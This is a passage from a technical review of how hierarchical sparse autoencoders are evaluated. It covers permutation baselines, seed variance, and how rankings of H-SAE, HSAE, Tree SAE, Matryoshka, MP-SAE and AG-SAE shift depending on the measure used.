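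The example trees are small enough that every case can be counted. There are 35 ways to divide the shallow tree's leaves into two groups of four, so its p-value on Robinson–Foulds distance is 1/35, or 0.029. The misplaced-leaf tree has the same p-value because its two matching clusters are both pairs, and the chance that both match is 1/7 × 1/5 = 1/35. On ancestor F1 with internal names kept, the p-values are 1/70 for the shallow tree and 1/840 for the misplaced-leaf tree. A p-value measures the evidence that a tree is better than chance, not how good the tree is. Even weak agreement will be significant in a large tree, so the p-value should be reported with the rescaled score rather than in place of it.

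A thousand shuffles are enough for most purposes. They can show a p-value as low as 0.001, and the sampling error for p-values near 0.05 is about 0.007. Ten thousand shuffles reduce that error to 0.002, which is worthwhile for borderline results.

A full shuffle is also easy to beat, since a dictionary that only separates mammals from birds will pass, as the shallow tree does. Shuffling names only within mammals and within birds tests the finer structure. Triplet agreement for the shuffled reference then averages 0.90 instead of 0.33, and the shallow tree's score does not change, so its success comes entirely from the top split.

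Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ran a comparable test on sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model. Their theory predicts when an autoencoder's dictionary should represent a family of concepts, such as fruits, by one shared direction. To test it, they measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched each WordNet parent than its children, and correlated this gap with the theory's prediction. They then replaced the real children with children from other families, keeping family sizes the same where possible. None of 500 such replacements matched the real correlation at either of two layers, so p was 0.002, the lowest value that 500 draws allow. An alternative version of the measure failed at the deeper layer (p = 0.108), which is evidence that the test can reject a measure.

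Their first attempt shows why group size has to stay fixed. The score they had committed to in advance was the share of a family's words that have the same most active feature. If each of $K$ words has its own feature, this share is still $1/K$, so small families score higher automatically. The score's correlation with the prediction was +0.41, when the theory required −0.6 or lower, and it fell to nearly zero once they controlled for family size. They developed the replacement on 50 families and froze it before scoring new ones. Freezing the score in advance would also suit tree metrics, because an evaluator can choose among so many measures, cuts and cut-offs that one may well look significant by luck.

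Their shuffles do not jointly match how frequent the words are, how deep they lie in WordNet, how similar they look and how long the feature directions are. Frequency matters especially for trees built from co-activations, because a feature active on most inputs easily becomes a parent. Swapping names only between leaves of similar frequency would remove much of this problem.

Shuffling names tests how the features are arranged, but not whether training the dictionary contributed anything. To test that, one can run the whole procedure, including the node matching, on a dictionary with random parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* froze some components at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. These tests did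 not score a hierarchy, but the results make it plausible that a partly random dictionary would also yield a tree that scores well above the shuffled baseline. Grandien and colleagues give random baselines for several of their scores, but not from untrained dictionaries.

Finally, the test needs several training runs, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) transferred graphs of how features influence one another from one run to another. Pairing features one-to-one reproduced only 22% of the original graph, and allowing several features to replace one raised this to 57%.

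Running more shuffles can't make up for having too few seeds, because shuffles only show what chance would produce for a given tree, not how much the tree itself varies from seed to seed. The two can be combined by averaging the real score over the seeds, using only leaves that every run recovered, and then, for each shuffle, applying the same exchange of names to all the trees and averaging again. Shuffling each tree separately would treat the runs as independent, although they learned from the same activations and probably share many of their chance matches. The shuffled averages would then vary too little, and the p-value would usually be too small. A comparison of two types of autoencoder should use the spread of rescaled scores across seeds, because two trees can both score far better than chance without either being reliably better than the other.

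## How rankings of sparse autoencoders change with the measure

No sparse autoencoder is best overall in the example scores from the earlier sections. In the table, lower scores are better in the first four rows and higher scores are better in the rest.

| Measure | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf | Incomplete | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, unit costs | 4 | 2 | 2 | misplaced-leaf and incomplete |
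| Robinson–Foulds, missing leaves counted | 4 | 7 | 6 | shallow |
| Robinson–Foulds, shared leaves only | 4 | 7 | 0 | incomplete |
| Robinson–Foulds with credit for similar clusters | 4 | 2.57 | 3 | misplaced-leaf |
| Purity, mammals and birds | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | shallow and incomplete |
| Purity, four small groups | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | incomplete |
| Ancestor F1 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.89 | misplaced-leaf |
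| Edge F1 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.92 | misplaced-leaf |
| Triplet agreement, out of all 56 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.36 | shallow |
| Correlation of LCA depths, shared leaves only | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1.00 | incomplete |

Each tree ranks first alone in at least two rows, and every measure in the table is a defensible choice. The incomplete tree's rank depends mainly on how a measure treats its missing leaves. It is first or tied for first on every leaf-based measure that drops them, but on none that counts them. The order of the other two trees depends on which fault the measure penalizes more. The shallow tree does better when the split between mammals and birds determines most of the score, as with triplets, or when one misplaced leaf makes several clusters wrong, as with Robinson–Foulds distance. The misplaced-leaf tree does better on measures that count nodes, links or ancestor pairs, or that give credit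 for nearly correct clusters.

Studies of real dictionaries show similar reversals, although the comparisons below test the links between features using their activations, directions or written labels, without a reference taxonomy. Two of the autoencoders have similar names. H-SAE, by Muchane and colleagues, has a small autoencoder under each general feature. HSAE, by Luo and colleagues, is a series of increasingly large dictionaries.

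### Seven measures that need no labels

Grandien and colleagues are the only team in this comparison that did not also propose its own autoencoder. They listed the properties a hierarchy of concepts should have and turned the list into seven measures.

| Measure | Calculated for each | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | feature | average similarity of the images on which it is active, weighted by its strength |
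| Hierarchical abstractness | link | 1 if the child's monosemanticity is higher than the parent's, otherwise 0 |
| Sibling similarity | family | average similarity between pairs of children |
| Activation implication | link | share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active |
| Activation dominance | link | among inputs where both are active, the share on which the parent is at least as strong |
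| Refinement frequency | family | share of the parent's active inputs on which at least one child is active |
| Conditional correlation | family | rank correlation between the strengths of the parent and its strongest child, where any child is active |

Here a family is a parent with its children. The similarity of two images is the cosine between their embeddings, so monosemanticity is

$$s(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j},$$

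where $a_i$ is the feature's strength on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $e_i$ is the image's embedding. A dog feature should score higher than an animal feature, because pictures of dogs resemble one another more than pictures of animals do.

The last four measures can give different values for the same link. In the co-activation example from the first section, the dog feature had strengths 5, 3, 1 and 1 on four inputs, and the mammal feature had strengths 4, 4, 2 and 0. If *dog* is the only child of *mammal*, implication and refinement frequency equal the two plain co-activation values from that section, 0.75 and 0.15. Dominance is 2/3 = 0.67, because the mammal feature is stronger on two of the three inputs they share. Conditional correlation is 0.89, because the two features mostly grow stronger together.

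The refinement frequency may be low only because other child features are missing. If the 17 inputs on which only the mammal feature is active show cats, horses and cows, adding features for those animals would raise the frequency to 1. Dominance need not be perfect either. For example, one learned hierarchy places a feature for eggs below a feature for chickens, but an input can reasonably give stronger evidence that an egg is present than that a chicken laid it.

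Averaging scores over links gives a parent with 100 children 100 times the weight of a parent with one, while averaging over families weights both equally.

### Six autoencoders on three vision models

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of autoencoder on captioned images from the web. They represented the images with CLIP, DINOv2, and Gemma-4 E2B, a small language model that also accepts images. Each dictionary had about 6,144 features. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP. Unexplained variance is the share of variation in the embeddings that the reconstruction misses. The root that joins all the pieces has depth 0.

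| Autoencoder | Unexplained variance | Nodes | Links | Greatest depth | Nodes at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.110 | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.136 | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 0.107 | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 0.112 | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 0.115 | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |
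| MP-SAE | 0.061 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit, reconstructs best on all three vision models, yet its graph on CLIP is empty. Matching pursuit chooses one direction, subtracts that direction's contribution from the input, and chooses the next direction to fit what remains. Once a dog direction has explained most of what a mammal direction could explain, the mammal feature has little left to explain and may not activate. Grandien and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the empty graph. The result therefore shows that related features are seldom active together, but the dictionary may still contain general and specific features. According to Cao and colleagues, MP-SAE's designers had shown that it could learn a hierarchy in artificial data that other autoencoders could not fully reconstruct.

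The Matryoshka autoencoder with nested sparsity limits has about 34% of its nodes at depth 3 or more, compared with 4% for the top-k autoencoder. Some of this depth may come from near-duplicates. For around 1,700 of its features, about half of the graph, more than half of the inputs that activate either the feature or its closest sibling activate both. This overlap is mostly in the lower levels. Features at the second level are clearly more specific than those at the first, but monosemanticity scores are similar further down.

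The ranking of the other types depends on the measure. Top-k produces sensible families, with strong abstractness and sibling similarity, but its parents and children are inconsistent in strength, and its parents are seldom active at the same time as any of their children. The Matryoshka with nested dictionary sizes has better co-activation, but its monosemanticity and abstractness are near chance. EWG-SAE is no better than top-k and often slightly worse. The Matryoshka with nested sparsity limits is the best balanced overall, although soft absorption is common in every type.

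These patterns held across the three vision models, but the order of graph sizes changed between models. EWG-SAE's graph was less than half the size of top-k's on CLIP but larger on Gemma-4, with 1,096 nodes against 854.

### Orderly activation without sensible links

H-SAE has the most orderly activations, because its design makes implication perfect and refinement frequency high. But its abstractness is close to 0, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. By this measure, the child is more general than its parent in nearly every link. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the children. For example, one parent is active on kitchens and living rooms, but its children have no clear connection to either. A child that is active on unrelated images has low monosemanticity, so it counts as general even if it has no meaning.

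Muchane and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about H-SAE, but mostly with different tests. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found less absorption and less duplication between languages than in a standard autoencoder. To measure duplication, they translated sentences and compared the eight strongest features on the final token of each version. Out of a possible 16 features, the English and French sets differed by 8.4 on average, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. This is evidence that H-SAE's general features are shared between languages, but it does not test the links between general and specific features. They supported those links with examples, such as an airport feature above features for US airports and airport size.

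The two studies also used H-SAE at very different sizes. Muchane and colleagues took their examples from dictionaries with about 8,000 or 16,000 general features. Grandien and colleagues gave H-SAE only 361 general features, to keep all dictionaries the same size, and 32 of these had to be active on every image. The average general feature was therefore active on about 9% of images. Few features that broad can represent precise concepts, so Grandien and colleagues' result is weak evidence about larger versions.

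H-SAE also exposes a problem with raw sibling similarity. The measure uses the same 20-image averages as the cophenetic correlation. If a feature's 20 images are unrelated, averaging cancels their differences, and the averages for any two such features look alike. Near-random features on CLIP have a monosemanticity of about 0.46. If two random images have that similarity, the averages of two random sets of 20 images have a similarity of

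$$\frac{0.46}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.46} = 0.94.$$

Even meaningless features can have high sibling similarity. On CLIP, the average similarity between any two H-SAE features is 0.85, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for the other types of autoencoder. A sibling similarity of 0.80 would therefore be well above chance for top-k but below chance for H-SAE. Grandien and colleagues account for this by comparing each type with its own chance value.

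Their check on the 1,000-class ImageNet hierarchy supports the abstractness measure, as noted in the first section. Sibling similarity averaged 0.86, but they give no value for unrelated ImageNet classes, so that figure alone does not show that sibling similarity can identify true siblings. The check cannot test the co-activation measures, because every image of a child class also belongs to the parent class by definition.

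### Tree SAE's test for false parents

Cao and colleagues argue that co-activation is necessary for a parent–child link but not sufficient. The meaningless parent and the mistaken child of the time feature, both described earlier, came from their own Tree SAE. They found the same fault in other dictionaries, including a Matryoshka autoencoder in which a parent feature was active on 98% of its child's inputs but was unrelated to the child.

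Their remedy is a second condition, based on the same linear probes that exposed the meaningless parent. The score is

$$S(p,c) = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right),$$

where $d_c^*$, $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of the child's probe, the child and the parent, all of length 1. If the probe direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the dog feature and 0.3 with the mammal feature, the score is 0.3.

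Direction is not sufficient either. For a feature active on *Monday*, a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" had the second-highest cosine with the probe, and the time feature had only the third-highest. Choosing by direction alone would therefore have made the prefix feature the parent, so Cao and colleagues require both conditions.

The comparison used dictionaries of about 24,000 features from GPT-2 small, an early language model, with 100 parents sampled from the more frequently active half of each dictionary. A link passed if both its parent and its child were among the five features closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAE had substantially more passing links than top-k, Matryoshka or MP-SAE. Its built-in tree did slightly better than links found afterwards by masked cosine similarity, but Tree SAE beat the other autoencoders with either method.

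The top-five rule can penalise hierarchies for being more detailed. Suppose a dictionary has features for mammals, dogs and eight breeds of dog. The five features closest to the corgi probe might all be breeds, so a correct link from *dog* to *corgi* would fail. A link to a meaningless child feature can also pass, because the probe learns whatever the child responds to.

The test is also close to Tree SAE's training objective. Tree SAE has several layers of features and is trained so that each layer, combined with the layers above it in the tree, reconstructs the input. For a simplified case with one parent and one child, Cao and colleagues show that this moves the parent towards the child's concept. Better results on their test are therefore partly evidence that the training worked as intended, although they report that some built-in links still violate the condition.

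MP-SAE again had the best reconstruction, but it did worse than top-k on absorption and splitting. Tree SAE and Matryoshka scored about the same on those two measures, and both beat top-k. Absorption scores alone would therefore not have shown Tree SAE's advantage in finding links.

### How HSAE scored on its own measures

Luo and colleagues use two co-activation probabilities, one in each direction, and a count of mismatched parents. A parent such as *mammal* adds 1 to the count if it is inactive while a child such as *carnivore* is active, or if it is active while none of its children is. The count therefore combines two faults that Grandien and colleagues measure separately, through implication and refinement frequency.

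The baseline is a set of ordinary autoencoders of the same sizes, trained independently and then linked by the same similarity rule. Each cell lists HSAE's value, then the baseline's.

| Model and layer | Parent active when child is | Child active when parent is | Mismatched parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
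| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

HSAE scores better than the baseline on every measure within each row, but comparisons between rows depend on the measure. HSAE on Qwen has fewer mismatches than the baseline on layer 13 of Gemma (28.7 against 36.1), but its parent features are active far less often when their child features are (0.347 against 0.662). Because the Qwen average is 0.347, at most 39% of its links could have a co-activation of at least 0.9, the threshold that Grandien and colleagues used to accept a link.

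The mismatch count also grows with the number of active features. On layer 13 of Gemma, HSAE had 21.3 mismatches with about 50 active features and 46.3 with about 100. That is 0.43 and 0.46 mismatches per active feature, so the hierarchy was only slightly less consistent with more active features. The baseline had 0.72 and 0.79 mismatches per active feature.

Part of HSAE's advantage comes from its training, which penalizes differences between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's. Removing that penalty raised the mismatch count from 21.3 to 29.7, which is still better than the baseline's 36.1. The increase shows that the measure closely follows the training objective.

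As a more independent test, Luo and colleagues sampled 5,000 links and gave a language model, Qwen3-Max, examples of text on which each pair of features was strongly active. It accepted a larger share of HSAE's links than of the baseline's. However, they asked it only whether the two features had a parent–child relationship, not which was the parent. A reversed link could therefore pass, though it would be an error under the abstractness measure.

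HSAE's absorption results also depend on dictionary size. At 2,048 features, its absorption score was 1.7%, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.2%. At 16,384 features, it was 7.8%, half the baseline's 15.6%.

### Three checks on Gemma-2-2B

Shen and colleagues compared Tree SAE, HSAE and a Matryoshka autoencoder with AG-SAE, their own method for learning features with several parents. They also included a standard autoencoder whose graph they built after training, with the same search over possible parents as AG-SAE. All the dictionaries came from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Three checks tested each relation between a child and its parents:

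- Predictive validity tests whether the dependence between a child and its parents holds up on unseen activations.
- Non-redundancy tests whether the child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve.
- Semantic validity tests whether a language model judges the features' written labels to be coherently related, without knowing which method produced them.

The last two columns give the percentage of single-parent relations that passed the semantic check and the percentage of all sampled relations that passed all three checks.

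| Autoencoder | Absorption (%) | Active features | Explained variance | Semantic check, single parent (%) | All three checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 9.16 | 50.1 | 0.670 | 76.88 | 69.56 |
| HSAE | 10.24 | 50.0 | 0.665 | 56.88 | 51.13 |
| Standard, graph built afterwards | 51.39 | 50.0 | 0.668 | 69.13 | 40.63 |
| Matryoshka, several parents | 12.71 | 50.0 | 0.680 | 30.38 | 25.44 |
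| Matryoshka, best parent only | 12.71 | 50.0 | 0.680 | 24.25 | 22.38 |
| Tree SAE | 5.11 | 40.8 | 0.663 | 23.25 | 18.75 |

Tree SAE ranks first on absorption but last on the combined checks. The standard autoencoder has by far the worst absorption, but its relations pass the semantic check almost three times as often as Tree SAE's. A dictionary can avoid absorption and still have links to the wrong features. Shen and colleagues also note that having fewer active features improves Tree SAE's absorption score.

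HSAE's lead over the standard autoencoder is less certain than it appears in the last column, because HSAE has only single-parent relations, while the standard autoencoder's score also includes multi-parent relations, which are harder to get right. The percentages are consistent with samples of 800 relations of each kind. If the samples were that size, between 48.6% and 69.1% of the standard autoencoder's single-parent relations passed all three checks, so it may do better on these relations than HSAE, which scored 51.1%. The same calculation gives AG-SAE at least 64.1%, so AG-SAE leads HSAE even on single-parent relations alone.

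The predictive and non-redundancy checks resemble the criteria that AG-SAE uses to choose parents, and its training loss encourages the same properties. On single-parent relations, AG-SAE passed the predictive check 99.75% of the time and the non-redundancy check 97.00% of the time. The semantic check is better evidence for the method because the written labels were not used to build the graph. On this check, AG-SAE's lead over the standard autoencoder is smaller, at 7.75 percentage points for single-parent relations and 16.75 points for multi-parent ones.

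Tree SAE's low scores may partly reflect different assumptions about whether a parent's direction should resemble its child's. Cao and colleagues found that parents and children with perfect co-activation had an average absolute cosine of only 0.044, so their directions were almost perpendicular. If the predictive check requires the parent's contribution to resemble the child's, as AG-SAE's own criterion does, such links would tend to fail even when they made sense. This would not explain the equally low semantic score.

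Training settings are another possible cause. Cao and colleagues developed Tree SAE on GPT-2 small and found that changing some settings helped on Gemma-2-2B. A rival team may not find the best settings for a method it did not design. The two studies disagree on whether Tree SAE or Matryoshka ranks higher, and they use different models, settings and tests.

Absolute values also differ between studies. The standard autoencoder's absorption is 51% here, compared with at most 16% in Luo and colleagues' tests on the same layer of the same model. The two teams used different activation functions and possibly different dictionary sizes.

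### Different graphs from the same dictionary

Most of these dictionaries contain no links between features, so their scores also depend on the method used to add links. When Grandien and colleagues changed the co-activation threshold in their method, the size of the graphs and some co-activation scores changed, but the order of the autoencoders stayed largely the same. Leaving out the pruning steps made some graphs larger and lowered their monosemanticity and refinement frequency. One of those steps removes any feature whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary (about 307 features), which would eliminate many meaningless parents of the kind Cao and colleagues describe.

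Replacing co-activation with masked cosine similarity preserved the main trends, but MP-SAE's graph on CLIP grew from empty to about 504 nodes. Its dominance score was 0.94, so parents were nearly always at least as strong as their children when both were active. The hierarchy would look excellent judged by dominance alone, but its implication score was only 0.12 and its abstractness 0.03.

Results depend even on which version of masked cosine similarity is used. Cao and colleagues tried four versions on their Tree SAEs. The best treated features as either active or inactive, while the worst used activation strengths and scaled the result by the features' maximum activations. Shen and colleagues used a scaled version for their Matryoshka baseline, so the baseline's low scores may partly come from how they linked its features.

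Reducing a graph to a tree can also remove most of its links. Based on the counts for CLIP, keeping one parent per feature would delete about 68% of EWG-SAE's links, 52% of those in the Matryoshka with nested sparsity limits, 35% of top-k's, and none of H-SAE's. The share of the graph that a tree metric scores would therefore vary widely between these autoencoders. In the comparison on Gemma-2-2B, keeping only the best parent lowered the semantic score of the same Matryoshka dictionary from 30.38% to 24.25%.

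The largest effect appeared when Shen and colleagues kept one dictionary fixed and changed only how they chose parents. The share of multi-parent relations that passed the predictive check rose from 34.80% when they selected each parent separately to 66.13% when they selected whole sets of parents together. This gain of 31 percentage points is about as large as AG-SAE's 29-point lead over the standard autoencoder on the combined checks.
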